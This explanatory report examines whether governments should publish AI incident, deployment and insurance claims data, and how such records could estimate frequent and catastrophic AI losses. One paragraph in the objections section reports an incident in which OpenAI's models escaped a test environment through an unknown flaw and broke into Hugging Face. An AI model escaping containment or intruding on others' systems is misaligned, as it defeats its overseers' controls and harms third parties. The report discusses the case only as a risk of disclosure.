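# Public release of AI incident and deployment data for estimating catastrophic risk

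## What data are at issue, and why would anyone publish them?

AI incident data are records of the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause, and deployment data are records of how people use those systems. AI companies, their customers, insurers, courts and regulators each hold some of these records, and they keep most of them private. A government could collect and publish the records, as some governments already do for flood insurance claims and automated vehicle crashes. People outside the AI and insurance industries could then estimate for themselves how often AI systems fail, what the failures cost, and how likely a very large loss is.

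### One failure, three records

In a hypothetical case, a distributor of machine parts lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions with little human oversight. The distributor is the *deployer* because it puts the system to use. The company that supplies the underlying model is the *model provider*. In one month the agent makes 20,000 payments. Partway through the month, the provider updates the model, and the agent begins to misread the bank details on one style of invoice. It sends 40 payments, totaling $600,000, to the wrong accounts. A clerk notices ten more misdirected payments and stops them before the bank releases the money. The distributor recovers $400,000 from the recipients and loses the other $200,000.

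*Incident data* describe events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. In this case they cover the 40 wrong payments, with their dates, amounts and cause. The ten payments that the clerk stopped are *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, and a good incident record would include them too. *Deployment data* describe how a system is used, including which model the agent runs on, what the distributor uses it for, how many payments it makes, and that a clerk checks some of them. Such data exist whether or not anything goes wrong. *Claims data* are an insurer's records of losses reported, paid, refused or still open. If the distributor claims its $200,000 and bears the first $50,000 itself, the insurer will record a payment of $150,000, so the amount recorded for the same failure depends on whose record one reads.

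Insurers already plan for similar cases. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, for small and medium-sized US firms that use AI agents. The policy may cover losses including misdirected transactions.

A few terms turn such records into estimates. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, in this case 20,000 payments. *Frequency* is how often losses occur per unit of exposure: 40 in 20,000, or two per thousand. *Severity* is how large each loss is, here $5,000 on average after the recoveries. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

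0.002 × $5,000 × 20,000 = $200,000

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium formula for AI insurance centred on the same product. The July 2026 report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and has co-authors from insurers, universities and AI laboratories.

Exposure is the term that people most often lack. Suppose a rival firm's agent made five wrong payments out of 500. Its failure rate would be ten per thousand, five times that of the distributor's agent, but anyone who saw only the error counts would think it much safer. Frequency also depends on a counting rule. The distributor's 40 wrong payments all came from one faulty update, so an insurer might treat them as a single loss. Insurance contracts contain clauses to settle this, and Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars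 once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

Averages can also hide *tail risk*, the chance of losses far larger than those usually seen. If 39 of the 40 payments were for a little under $11,000 each and one was for $180,000, the mean would still be $15,000. Actual AI losses already vary enormously. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, cites both the CAD 812 that Air Canada lost over a chatbot's false statements and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

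### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

The faulty update would have reached other firms as well as the distributor. If 3,000 firms ran the same agent and each lost $200,000, the total would be $600 million. Insurers use the term *accumulation* for many losses that arise at once from one shared cause. They worry about it in AI because three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count.

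An insurer would call a $600 million loss a catastrophe, but most people who write about AI policy would hardly count it as one. Trout and colleagues put the insurers' threshold at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, where losses begin to strain private insurers' capacity. They call risk above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and think private markets can barely insure it. They note that AI policy writers often mean this larger kind when they say "catastrophic". They compare the lower range to the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, whose US losses they put in the tens of billions of dollars. They compare the upper range to the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion, and to COVID-19.

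Wrong payments like the distributor's would total $50 billion only if 250,000 such firms made them. The events that policy writers fear most, such as a biological attack that AI made easier, would probably not consist of many small claims. Records of ordinary failures are therefore much more relevant to the insurers' kind of catastrophe than to the policy writers' kind.

### Who holds what

Nobody sees everything that happened in the distributor's bad month. The model provider can see which version of the model the agent called, how often, and which tools it used, but it can't see that a supplier went unpaid. The distributor has detailed logs and knows about the near misses, but only for its own agent. It also has little reason to publicize them. Even the distributor may learn of a failure late because, as Trout and colleagues point out, agents often fail without crashing and go on producing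 plausible but wrong output.

The insurer sees at most a claim for misdirected funds, since covering lost financial assets generally requires a separate crime policy, and according to CSIS most enterprises do not carry one. A court would learn of the matter only if someone sued, and many suits settle in private or end years after the event. Regulators see what the law requires firms to report. Under the EU's AI Act that will include serious incidents, but much of the material will stay with the authorities. Academics and non-profit groups compile public lists of AI incidents from public information, but these lists rarely give the cost in dollars.

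### Why insurers know so little about AI losses

Even insurers mostly lack good figures on AI losses, because these losses fall under policies that never mention AI. The trade calls this *silent coverage*. The policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes a risk, so the insurer may have to pay for losses that it never priced. Insurers record a claim under such a policy as a crime loss, a cyber loss or a professional error. They don't have to mark it as an AI loss, and if they don't, nobody can later count it as one.

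Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. The broker Aon gives a similar figure for AI risks in general in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The agreement adds less support than it seems to, because three Aon employees co-wrote the AIUC report, and both figures can only be rough when policies do not name the risk. Commercial interests are also involved. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new AI policies. There is better evidence that insurers know little about how their clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and, according to CSIS, concluded that insurers are "remote to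 insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it when they write a policy.

Many insurers are now securing the right to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose coverage because of a plaintiff's allegation alone.

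CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites press reports that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of large insurers' requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. These figures count permissions, which an insurer can hold without using. AIG has said that it adopts the standard forms automatically and has no current plans to apply the exclusion. The standard exclusions also would not apply to the distributor's loss, which involves no injury or property damage.

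Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of companies, have objected to AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that exclusions would be a "backward step", and its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect the problem to be temporary. They think existing policies already cover some AI claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS quotes their view in order to respond to it.

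Exclusions remove the ambiguity about whether a policy covers AI, but a firm that knows its policy excludes AI may never file a claim, in which case the loss won't appear in insurers' records. Policies that expressly cover AI would produce better data because they would put AI losses under a separate label. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that insurers are responding with a mix of exclusions, endorsements that amend existing policies, affirmative coverage, and policies that don't mention AI.

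The affirmative policies are still small. CSIS reports that specialist insurers cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and Munich Re and AIUC both offer up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement alone. Low limits also mean that insurers may not record the full size of the largest losses, which matter most for estimating the tail. An insurer that owes at most $50 million has no need to establish whether the customer lost $60 million or $6 billion.

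### The case for publication

Economists call something a *public good* when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Loss data always meet the first condition, and they meet the second once they are published. Trout and colleagues apply the term to anonymised, aggregated incident data. One insurer with a dozen AI claims cannot estimate how often losses occur, but fifty insurers who pool their claims perhaps can. Each insurer still has a reason to withhold its data, because private data give it an edge in pricing a new line of business. US competition law has an exemption that lets insurers pool claims. Trout and colleagues also think the edge will be short-lived in AI, because a year-old loss may involve a model that nobody runs any more.

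This argument alone supports pooling data, but a pool can be private. Large cyber insurers formed one in 2021, CyberAcuView, which supplies analysis to its members. Releasing data to everyone requires further reasons, and the better one is that it allows independent checking. Most current figures on AI risk come from firms that sell models, insurance or advice. Estimates from interested parties can differ widely from official ones, as they did for nuclear power. Insurers once put serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put them at one in 20,000. A later study, which Trout and colleagues cite, found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude, so the official figure was the one that needed correcting. Only a record of both incidents and reactor-years could have settled the matter.

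Publication would also help newcomers. New insurers, university groups and firms that build catastrophe models have no past claims to learn from. If the established companies don't share their data, they will remain the only ones in the business of estimating the risk.

### The case against

Some objections concern harm to the people and firms in the records. The distributor's incident report might identify the supplier who went unpaid and the clerk who missed the first 40 errors, and a supplier's lawyer could use it against the distributor. Firms that face this legal risk sometimes prefer not to investigate at all, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging findings. Deployment data could also expose trade secrets, because the number of payments an agent makes and the instructions it works under reveal a good deal about a business.

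A CSIS paper argues that AI records are less sensitive than records of cyberattacks, since an attacker can't use the news that a system invented a medical billing code. That seems right for billing codes but is less convincing for the July 2026 incident that the same paper recounts, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A full public account of such an incident, published before the flaw was fixed, could show attackers how to exploit it.

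Published figures may also mislead. A deployer that logs every error will look worse than one that logs none, and the biggest user of agents will usually have the most incidents even if its agents are the safest. Readers who see only counts will draw the wrong conclusion, and firms that expect this will report less.

### Collecting and publishing

Much of this disagreement eases if we separate whether a regulator should collect the records from whether it should release them to the public. A regulator can require reports and keep them confidential, publish only totals, or make a *record-level release*, with one row for each incident, claim or transaction. Such a release usually follows *redaction*, which means removing details that would identify someone or making them less precise.

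This choice determines what an outsider can learn. A confidential report on the distributor would tell them nothing. Totals would give a rate of two wrong payments per thousand and an average of $15,000, but would not show that one payment was for $180,000. An outsider would need the separate rows to see that, and would need rows that name the model version to connect the distributor's trouble with the same trouble at 2,999 other firms. Totals can still be useful. Trout and colleagues used summary figures on cyber insurance collected by US insurance regulators to show that the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quarters of large cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware attacks surged.

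A regulator's plans for publishing reports also affect which reports it receives. Pilots send tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. CSIS wants a similar arrangement for AI, with a voluntary database of anonymised reports and a compulsory database for severe incidents. Litigants and people making freedom-of-information requests could not obtain the contents of the compulsory database. This protection would probably bring in more reports, but outsiders would lose their usual ways of getting official records and would see only what the law expressly required the government to publish.

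## What do public records of AI harm and use show now?

The distributor's misdirected payments would probably not appear in any public list of AI incidents. These lists depend almost entirely on lawsuits, press reports and volunteers, and the payments led to no lawsuit or newspaper coverage. The lists show a steep rise in recorded harm since 2023, but we can't tell from them whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because nobody publishes a matching count of how much people use the systems.

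### Where the entries come from

Most counts of AI incidents start from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and experts submit reports, usually news articles, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. An entry typically gives a date, a short description, and the parties alleged to have built the system, deployed it, or been harmed by it. Trout and colleagues call the total a "known floor" on the true number of incidents, because an event enters the database only if the media cover it or somebody submits it.

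MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to analyze the same reports. The model classifies each incident, scores the severity of the harm in ten categories and gives a confidence level for the classification. According to MIT, the model's classifications agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article supporting this claim has not yet been published. MIT also warns that the reports vary in depth and reliability, and it advises readers to treat any trend as indicative until further analysis confirms it. A better classifier would not help much with this problem, because it can't supply a cost or a cause that the original article left out.

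The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software finds and sorts news reports of incidents and of hazards, which are roughly what insurers call near misses. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, analysed the monitor's data in a 2026 paper, "Understanding AI risk". According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, 95.5 per cent of the incidents raised issues of accountability and 82.1 per cent raised issues of transparency. The accountability label is so common that it does little to distinguish one incident from another. Eling also found that the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This comparison covers only recorded incidents, so it doesn't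 show that supervision halves the danger. The unsupervised group may contain more vehicles and machines.

George Washington University keeps a database of AI litigation. Each entry covers one dispute and lists the parties, court, facts, type of algorithm, legal issues and latest activity. Trout and colleagues started with 415 entries and removed four duplicates, leaving 411. One of the duplicated disputes was a defamation suit against OpenAI, listed once under a state court and once under a federal one. They then searched for generative AI, chatbots and the names of well-known models, which narrowed the set to 217 disputes, 173 of them filed between 2023 and 2025. They deliberately excluded suits over self-driving cars, facial recognition and hiring algorithms unless a generative model was also involved.

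Another count of American generative AI lawsuits is four times as large. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the firm Testudo, found more than 700 between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Gallagher Re's period is three years longer, but most of its suits must be recent, since it reports that they grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The gap therefore comes mainly from differences in what each group searched and what it counted as a generative AI case.

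Incident lists and court records also differ in the kinds of harm they show. RAND examined both for its September 2026 report and found that misinformation dominates the incidents while intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. This is to be expected, because a chatbot's false answer may mislead thousands of people without giving any of them a reason to sue, whereas a publisher whose books were used to train a model has a large claim and the money to pursue it. Estimating AI losses from court records alone would therefore make harm to copyright owners look like the main danger.

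### Incidents, lawsuits and claims

Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026) cites MIT's counts of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025 as evidence of rapid growth. The count rose 72 per cent in 2024 and 48 per cent in 2025. Eling found annual growth ranging from 29.7 to 62.2 per cent across four incident and litigation databases. Cases would double in about 32 months at the lowest rate and about 17 months at the highest. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that the broker WTW found growth of roughly 50 per cent a year for 2022 to 2024.

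Several of these numbers come from the same entries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Allianz takes its figures from MIT, which takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. The reinsurer Swiss Re used that database and a litigation database for its chart *Growing number of AI incidents*, and Trout and colleagues also use the AI Incident Database. If the press overlooks a type of failure, all of these counts will miss it. Eling cautions that his growth rates reflect reporting habits, wider adoption and changes in database coverage, as well as any change in risk, and that readers should not treat them as actuarial estimates of loss.

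Insurers' claims are much less alarming. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, puts the AI-related claims it is tracking in the millions of euros. A German version of its announcement, Allianz Suisse's *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, specifies that this figure is for reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay, so the final payments could be higher or lower. Allianz Commercial thinks the cases could easily cost the whole industry around $100 million. Even so, on current claims data, AI would not be among the 20 biggest causes of loss for commercial insurers. In Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, AI rose from tenth to second.

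Allianz Commercial attributes the difference to AI losses that insurers file under other headings or cannot identify. Michael Daum, who heads its centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" in the fuller text that IT-Online carried. He may be right, but Allianz has a commercial interest because it sells the insurance, and confirmed claims would also be few if AI had so far caused few insured losses. We can't tell from the claims data which explanation is correct until someone checks which losses in the cyber and crime files involved AI.

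The answer would also depend on what counts as an AI loss. Allianz Commercial's four categories are losses that an AI system causes directly, losses in which AI is a material factor, malicious acts that AI makes easier or faster, and losses that grow because a firm relied on AI and had no fallback. Its examples of current claims are accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, which belong in the first category, and suits by shareholders who say that executives misled them about AI, which belong in the second. American shareholders filed seven such class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 in 2026 by August. These suits cost insurers money, but they are poor evidence of how often AI fails because a company can lose one without any AI system having malfunctioned.

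American insurers file their standard policy wording with state regulators, so outsiders can count exclusions for generative AI fairly precisely, but they have no comparable record of claims. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a review that found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions through July 2026, including those not yet in force.

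### What a doubling could mean

Suppose that next year's count of AI incidents is twice this year's. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists the possible reasons: systems may fail more often, people may report more of the failures, detection may improve, or companies may simply use twice as much AI. Each calls for a different policy, and the count alone can't distinguish them. A simple identity shows why:

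recorded incidents = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures recorded

The count doubles if any one of the three terms on the right doubles. It also doubles if exposure grows fourfold while the failure rate halves, in which case the systems are safer per use but do twice as much harm in total. Publishing a figure for exposure, the denominator, would remove one unknown but leave the other two multiplied together, so a falling rate of recorded incidents could still mean only that people had stopped reporting them.

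Santoro thinks autonomous vehicles are the one field that largely avoids the problem of a missing denominator, because regulators can count miles driven. In other fields, people often disagree about what to count. For deepfakes, the denominator might be the number of synthetic files generated, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which they could do harm. No registry records any of these. In hiring, a Harvard Business School report that Santoro cites found that an estimated 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and that over 90 per cent of employers with such software rely on it for the first cut. These figures count employers, but calculating a discrimination rate would require the number of applicants whose prospects the software affected, which neither employers nor vendors have to disclose.

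Medicine is Santoro's hardest case, even though hospitals already track adverse events. He considers three units for the denominator. The narrowest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can generate hundreds of these. A broader unit is a decision in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is any patient encounter during which an AI system is running.

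The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose two hospitals each record ten adverse outcomes. The first has 1,000 AI-assisted encounters that generate 200,000 outputs, and the second has 2,000 encounters that generate 100,000 outputs. The first hospital's rate is twice the second's per encounter (1 in 100 against 1 in 200) but half the second's per output (1 in 20,000 against 1 in 10,000). Both calculations are correct, so a hospital that could pick its own denominator could publish the rate that makes it look safer.

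Santoro sees one advantage in using clinical decisions as the denominator: better logging could make them countable. Most electronic health records don't yet mark which decisions involved AI. He cautions that a rate of adverse outcomes per decision would not show that AI caused them, since some patients would have done badly anyway. Establishing the cause would require a comparison with care given without AI. An overall rate could also hide a much higher rate for one group of patients, so he wants denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

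The AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact are trying to place each type of incident in a phase, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, using estimates of deployment. The project, which Santoro advises, still needs a source of deployment figures, and AI developers have the best ones.

### What developers publish about use

AI companies and those who study them publish a lot of data on AI use, but in units that don't match. OpenAI has reported ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, and Google has reported monthly users of its Gemini assistant. The research group Epoch AI compiles these figures along with estimates of *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on access to models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another company's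 model. Developers also study what people do with their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts samples of conversations by kind of work, but it reports only shares of an undisclosed total, and these can't serve as a denominator.

These figures don't add up to one measure of exposure. A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice among users, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with the system all day. Token counts can overstate use, because reasoning models can use vastly more tokens for slightly better answers, and Google's total includes AI that runs inside every search. Spending understates growth in use when prices fall, and it omits models that companies run in-house. The distributor's agent would add to tokens and spending but not to the number of ChatGPT users, and none of the figures would include the number of payments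 it had made.

Developers also publish records of misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the notices they receive about illegal content and what they remove on their own initiative. OpenAI has published such reports for 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic has published only one, too few to show a trend. Both companies disclose how many pieces of content they report to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic discloses how many accounts it bans.

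Banned accounts are hard to interpret as incidents, because a ban may follow real harm or prevent it. More bans could also mean that the company has hired more investigators. A single administrative decision can make up most of the recorded actions. OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make links to their ChatGPT conversations discoverable, and the bulk removal of those links accounted for over 80 per cent of the moderation actions that it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues reasonably excluded these removals from their data, but they could do so only because OpenAI had reported them as a separate category.

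### The AIUC ratio of incidents to use

An appendix to the AIUC report uses these records to try to determine whether AI incidents grew faster or slower than AI use between 2023 and 2025. Trout and colleagues wanted an absolute rate, like road deaths per mile driven, but accepted that they could not calculate one.

They first built an index of incidents from four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, the 173 lawsuits, and one combined series each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI series averages its European notices, its own moderation actions and its reports to the child protection centre. The Anthropic series averages banned accounts and reports to the same centre. Combining each company's figures prevents a developer with many disclosures from dominating the index.

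Their usage index has five series: ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on APIs. They gave business spending double weight because the other four mostly reflect consumer use. They rejected the developers' total revenue as a measure because it mixes consumer and business income, and because a subscription costs the same however much the customer uses it.

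The next step, *normalisation*, puts all the series on one scale by dividing each by its 2023 value. A series that went from 100 to 300 ends at 3, one that went from 10 to 50 ends at 5, and the average of the two is 4. The method ignores size, so a few hundred incidents can count as much as millions of moderation actions. It also needs a nonzero 2023 value, which several series lack. OpenAI's European reports and its message counts begin in 2024, and Anthropic's series can't be divided by its 2023 value because the company reported no content to the child protection centre that year.

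By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. Dividing one by the other gives

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196

so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent in two years. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that frontier AI is, on the whole, becoming more reliable per use.

Trout and colleagues then tested whether the result depended on any one source by removing each series in turn and recalculating. The ratio for 2025 ranged from 0.112 without ChatGPT's users to 0.309 without the AI Incident Database. When they removed series two at a time, 44 of the 45 combinations showed a clear decline. The exception was removing the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits together, which left only the companies' disclosures as the record of incidents. The incident index then rose to 145.8 times its 2023 level, which they attributed to the missing early data.

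One figure from these tests is hard to reproduce. If four series average 3.77, removing one can raise the average of the rest to at most 5.03, yet the published figure without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. The calculation must include a step that the appendix does not explain, presumably one that attaches the series that start in 2024. This probably doesn't affect the direction of the result, but an outsider would need the underlying numbers to be sure.

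A larger problem is that removing sources one or two at a time can't reveal an error they share. Much of the growth in use comes from businesses, whose API spending rose 25-fold, but none of the four incident series covers failures that businesses keep quiet. The press may also lose interest as AI becomes ordinary. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If the share of failures recorded had fallen by 80 per cent, the ratio would have fallen just as far even if the systems had not improved. Trout and colleagues argue that the companies' figures err in the other direction, because they include harms the companies prevented and grow as detection improves. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect.

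The appendix also contains one comparison in which both numbers come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's combined series of notices, removals and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12 per cent. The main index implies an average fall of about 56 per cent a year, so most of the apparent improvement disappears when both numbers describe the same product. However, Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection raised OpenAI's figures, which would hide some real improvement.

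Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They consider the incident index weaker than the usage index because it mixes actual harms, attempted misuse and untested legal allegations. They note that three annual values are too few to establish a statistical trend, and that consumer figures dominate the usage index although their report is about business agents. They claim only that use is growing substantially faster than recorded incidents, which the evidence supports. They also point out that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or show how losses are distributed. An index of this kind would count Air Canada's small chatbot loss and Anthropic's copyright settlement as one case each.

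## How far can recorded losses predict a catastrophe?

An index that gives every case the same weight can't be used to estimate the chance of a very large loss. Actuaries instead model the number of losses and their sizes separately, then combine the two. This method works fairly well for losses somewhat larger than those on record. For AI losses of $10 billion or more, it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with records of ordinary failures.

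### The number of losses and their size

The total loss in a year is

S = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_N

where N is the number of losses and each X is the size of one of them. Actuaries usually start by assuming that N follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 20 losses a year, the count will lie between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. The sizes come from a *severity distribution*, which gives the chance that a loss exceeds any given amount.

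The average total loss in a year is the average number of losses times their average size, the same calculation that gave $200,000 for the distributor. Analysts use simulation to estimate how bad a bad year could be. For each simulated year, a computer picks a random number of losses, picks a size for each, and adds them up. It repeats this many thousands of times. The 1-in-100-year loss is the total that only one simulated year in a hundred exceeds.

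*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies this model to the costs that heavy users impose on software subscriptions. Gomes warns that the Poisson assumption rarely fits usage data, because real counts vary more than it allows. AI losses probably have the same problem, since one faulty update can cause a burst of losses after months of none. An analyst can avoid this problem by counting all the losses from one cause as a single event. This leaves fewer events, some of them much larger, so the estimate depends more on an accurate severity distribution.

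### Extending the tail

Thousands of small losses reveal little about the shape of the distribution far above them, so analysts fit the tail separately. They choose a threshold u, discard everything below it, and often assume that the rest follow a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (x/u)^(−a)

The exponent a, the *tail index*, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare if a is 1, and a hundred times as rare if a is 2. The tail is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) fits such a line to large power failures and notes that the same line, extended, describes blackouts larger than any yet observed.

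Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect this shape. In the 1970s Balkema and de Haan, and separately Pickands, proved that for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family, the generalized Pareto. Some members of the family have a fixed maximum, some have tails that shrink exponentially, and the heavy-tailed ones behave like the Pareto distribution far from the threshold. An analyst can therefore model the largest losses without knowing how the smaller ones are distributed, and Gomes calls this approach standard for catastrophes. But the theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises and doesn't specify how high it must be, and a higher threshold leaves fewer losses to fit.

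An invented example shows what the method can deliver. Suppose that AI causes 20 losses a year above $1 million and that a is 1. The expected number of losses above $10 billion is then

20 × (10,000)^(−1) = 0.002 a year

or one in 500 years. In practice nobody knows a, and analysts have to estimate it from the recorded losses. For a Pareto tail the natural logarithm of x/u averages 1/a, so the usual estimate is the number of losses divided by the sum of those logarithms. Its standard error is about a/√n. With 100 losses, or five years of data in this example, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95 per cent range for a is about 0.8 to 1.2.

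Even a small uncertainty in a matters, because extrapolating from $1 million to $10 billion covers a factor of 10,000, so each change of 0.1 in a changes the estimated frequency 2.5-fold. The $10 billion loss could be a 1-in-79-year event or a 1-in-3,155-year event. The uncertainty about the yearly number of losses matters much less, because 100 losses in five years are enough to estimate it to within about 20 per cent.

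| Loss of at least | Central estimate: once in | Range with 100 losses | Range with 400 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 years | 2 to 13 years | 3 to 8 years |
| $1 billion | 50 years | 13 to 199 years | 25 to 100 years |
| $10 billion | 500 years | 79 to 3,155 years | 200 to 1,260 years |
| $50 billion | 2,500 years | 290 to 21,800 years | 850 to 7,400 years |

For losses close in size to those already recorded, the estimates are good enough to use. But at $50 billion, where Trout and colleagues' "societal-scale" risks begin, estimates based on 100 recorded losses span a 75-fold range. Having 400 losses would narrow the range considerably, but at 20 losses a year they would take 20 years to collect. An insurer that saw only a quarter of the market's losses would need 80 years, which is one statistical argument for pooling or publishing loss data.

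A tail this heavy also makes the simple expected-loss calculation unreliable. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) notes that a Pareto tail has an infinite mean when a is 1 or less, and that the mean is hard to estimate from a sample for any a up to 2. Real losses have some upper limit, but the average then depends on that limit. In the invented example, the average loss is $4.9 million if a policy limit caps each loss at $50 million, and $10.2 million if the cap is $10 billion. An insurer with low limits could price its policies quite well and still have little idea of the average cost to society.

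### A trial on cyber losses

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tries this kind of extrapolation on cyber insurance. It defines a catastrophe as a cyber event that costs the economy $1 billion or more. The best available list, which uses a threshold of $800 million, has 24 events in 30 years and only six in the last decade, too few to fit the tail of a loss distribution. The paper therefore adds "cyber kittens", events that cost less than $1 billion but hit at least two organizations.

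Henderson and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group the claims that shared a cause. The model traced over 5,000 claims to more than 150 events, and a manual check of 600 claims found four mistakes. Henderson and colleagues could not measure each event's cost from the claims, because deductibles and limits restrict what an insurer pays. Instead, they ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four known catastrophes of the period ranked in the top ten, although the attack on CDK Global, a software supplier to car dealers, ranked only seventh.

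They found a power law plausible, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. In the notation above, a is roughly 0.7 to 0.85. An event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020 to 2024 should then occur about once in 206 years, and they put its cost at $100 billion to $250 billion. A rough check gives a similar frequency. The largest event in five years is about a 1-in-5-year event, and one 100 times as large would be 25 to 49 times rarer, or once in 125 to 245 years.

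The cost is much less certain. The range implies that the largest event of the period cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion, but Trout and colleagues put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage, one of the four catastrophes, at tens of billions of dollars. By their estimate, an event 100 times as large would cost more than a trillion dollars. If experts disagree this much about a well-documented event in 2024, any cost estimate for a hypothetical extreme event is at best a guess.

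The estimated frequency also depends on Henderson and colleagues' stated assumption that small and large events come from the same distribution. Their data are consistent with this assumption, but the sample includes only four catastrophes, so the test could easily have missed a different pattern among the largest events.

### What a clean record can show

Sometimes the record contains no loss of the kind that people fear. Suppose that n independent trials each have a chance p of disaster. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty satisfies

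(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and so, when n is large, p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the distributor tests its agent on 3,000 payments and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. At 20,000 payments a month, that still allows up to 20 wrong payments. Bringing the limit down to one a month would take 60,000 clean tests.

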